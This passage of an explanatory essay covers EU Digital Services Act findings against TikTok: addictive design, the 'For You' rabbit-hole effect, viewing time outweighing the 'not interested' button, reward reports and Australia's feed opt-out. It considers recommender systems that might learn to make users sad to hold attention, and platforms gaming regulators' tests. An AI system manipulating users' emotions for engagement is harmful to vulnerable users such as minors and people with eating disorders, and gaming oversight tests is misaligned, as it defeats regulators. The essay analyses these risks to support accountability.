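The company also writes the risk assessment, so a lot depends on which risks it names. According to Isola, TikTok's 2023 report listed ten systemic risks and didn't explicitly mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission opened its investigation, TikTok added a category for online well-being, with measures such as a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram treat well-being as relevant to every risk, but don't separately analyse how designs that maximise engagement affect it.

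### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive and breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence: TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction.

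A central complaint from the Commission was that TikTok's assessment had disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could have tracked these as guardrail metrics. The Commission also thought that people could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily, and that parental controls required time and skill from parents.

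At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that TikTok reaches 170 million people in the EU and that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. He blamed the four design features. The figures show heavy use but not how much of it the design causes, since some of these children might otherwise spend the hours on another app. An experiment that removed infinite scroll for a random group would provide much better evidence, but only TikTok could easily run one.

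The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), and adapt its recommender. TikTok told Reuters the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (VideoWeek, 2026).

### The For You feed

The November findings concern what TikTok's recommender selects for the "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

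Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken this kind of action against an engagement-based recommender before. They chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but the officials believe the damage comes from seeing hundreds or thousands. A moderator who judges videos one at a time would therefore miss the problem.

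Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also tested TikTok, but kept their methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the claim that watching a type of video brings more of it, since investigators could establish this with scripted accounts. Testing without the algorithm is less helpful for explaining why the system behaves that way. Because the methods are secret, independent researchers can't repeat the tests, although TikTok can examine the evidence and challenge it.

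The claim about harm rests on different evidence. The Commission argues that repeated exposure may increase sadness and anxiety or worsen eating disorders, and it has to rely on experts and research about people to support this. When journalists asked about radicalisation, an official said the focus was on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

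The alleged breach is that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk inadequately and failed to reduce it effectively. Establishing this doesn't require proof that the recommender learned to make people sad because sad people watch more. The case is therefore much easier to bring than one about a learned strategy to change users, but a final decision against TikTok wouldn't show that such a strategy exists.

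### Watch time against a button

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's preliminary view is that tapping "not interested" on a TikTok video may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. Officials said the button stops working after a while, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and TikTok's measures to diversify the feed are ineffective.

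A simple scoring rule could produce this pattern. Under such a rule, a feed might add one point to a topic each time a user watches one of its videos to the end, and subtract three when she taps the button. If she taps once and then watches four more of these videos to the end, the topic scores one point higher than it did before she tapped. TikTok's weights aren't public, and its system is surely more complicated. But a person with an eating disorder may find it hard to look away from videos she has asked not to see, and a system that gives viewing time more weight than the button would count her viewing as interest.

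Outsiders could test the claim with three groups of scripted accounts. One would watch dieting videos to the end, another would do the same but also tap "not interested", and the last would tap the button and skip the videos. If the first two groups ended up with similar feeds and the third saw far fewer dieting videos, that would show that viewing time affects the feed more than the button does, at least for accounts like these.

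The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a recommendation signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The effect of disabling viewing time depends on where TikTok has to remove it. If TikTok removed it from the context but kept it in the reward, the system would still learn to hold people's attention, using its other data. Removing it from the reward as well would take away that incentive, though likes and comments would still favour some content that people later regret. Explicit feedback can also mislead a system, as the hearts on goodbyes did at Meta.

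Officials said the investigation directly inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely," a platform could comply by adding one minor signal of another kind and changing very little.

### Where the case stands

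TikTok has rejected the November findings. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. That reply doesn't address the claim about the weight of viewing time.

The findings remain preliminary. TikTok can now inspect the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. The Commission may then formally find the company non-compliant and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

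According to Világgazdaság, this is the fifth time the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking the rules, and none of the accusations has yet led to a fine. Preliminary findings in July 2026 concerned the safety of minors' accounts. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that earlier findings, from October 2025, concerned researchers' access to public data, which outsiders need to check TikTok's feed for themselves. A separate dispute over advertising transparency ended in December 2025, when the company made binding commitments.

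### Reward reports

Much of this investigation went into finding out things TikTok already knew. Gilbert and colleagues propose that operators record such things in *reward reports*. A report would explain the reward and state which kinds of feedback the system uses, which measures of success its designers considered, and why they chose its states and actions. An evaluation of the live system could trigger a revision. Existing documents called model cards and datasheets describe a trained model or a data set, whereas a reward report is meant to change along with the system.

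A report for the exercise app might record that a tap counts as success, that the team considered counting workouts in the following week instead but found them too slow to measure, and that nobody has checked how the messages affect people who are ill. In the report, the company might also commit to a review if mutes rise by a fifth. A regulator could then ask for the figures on mutes, and a researcher would know to script test accounts that suddenly stop recording exercise.

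The first version wouldn't include the warning strategy, since nobody had thought of it. The report would help outsiders decide where to look, but they would still need tests or internal records to find out what the system had learned and whether the report was truthful.

Gilbert and colleagues intend the reports for trade and commerce regulators, standards bodies, and civil society groups that study the unexpected effects of AI. They also want the reports to give people something to contest in court. The reports seem to have been little used so far. Some of the same researchers later wrote samples, including one for the film-recommendation site MovieLens, but no large platform appears to publish them. The DSA requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, but this is less than an account of what the system optimises and how the company monitors it.

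### Australia's switch

Australia's government has proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on understanding the algorithm. Its 2026 plan, "my feed, my way", would require social media companies to let users opt out of personalised recommendations and see a feed based on friends, family and pages they follow. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* reports that companies would also face fines if they failed to protect under-18s from harms such as pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders.

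An opt-out protects people from strategies that nobody has discovered yet, including any the system learns later, but only if they use it. The DSA already requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalisation, and a Commission official said that 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it. If that share applies to TikTok's 170 million users in the EU, about 340,000 people there use the feed.

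In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could, a hundred times TikTok's figure. Some of the difference must be the usual gap between what people say and what they do. The design of the option probably also matters, because about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed. People who find it hard to stop scrolling may also be among the least likely to switch.

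Opting out doesn't necessarily remove the algorithm's past influence either. As on X, an Australian who opts out after years on a personalised feed would keep a list of followed pages that the algorithm helped build.

The switch could still help researchers measure how a platform's feed affects people without the company's help. They could pay a random half of their volunteers to use the switch for several weeks, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.
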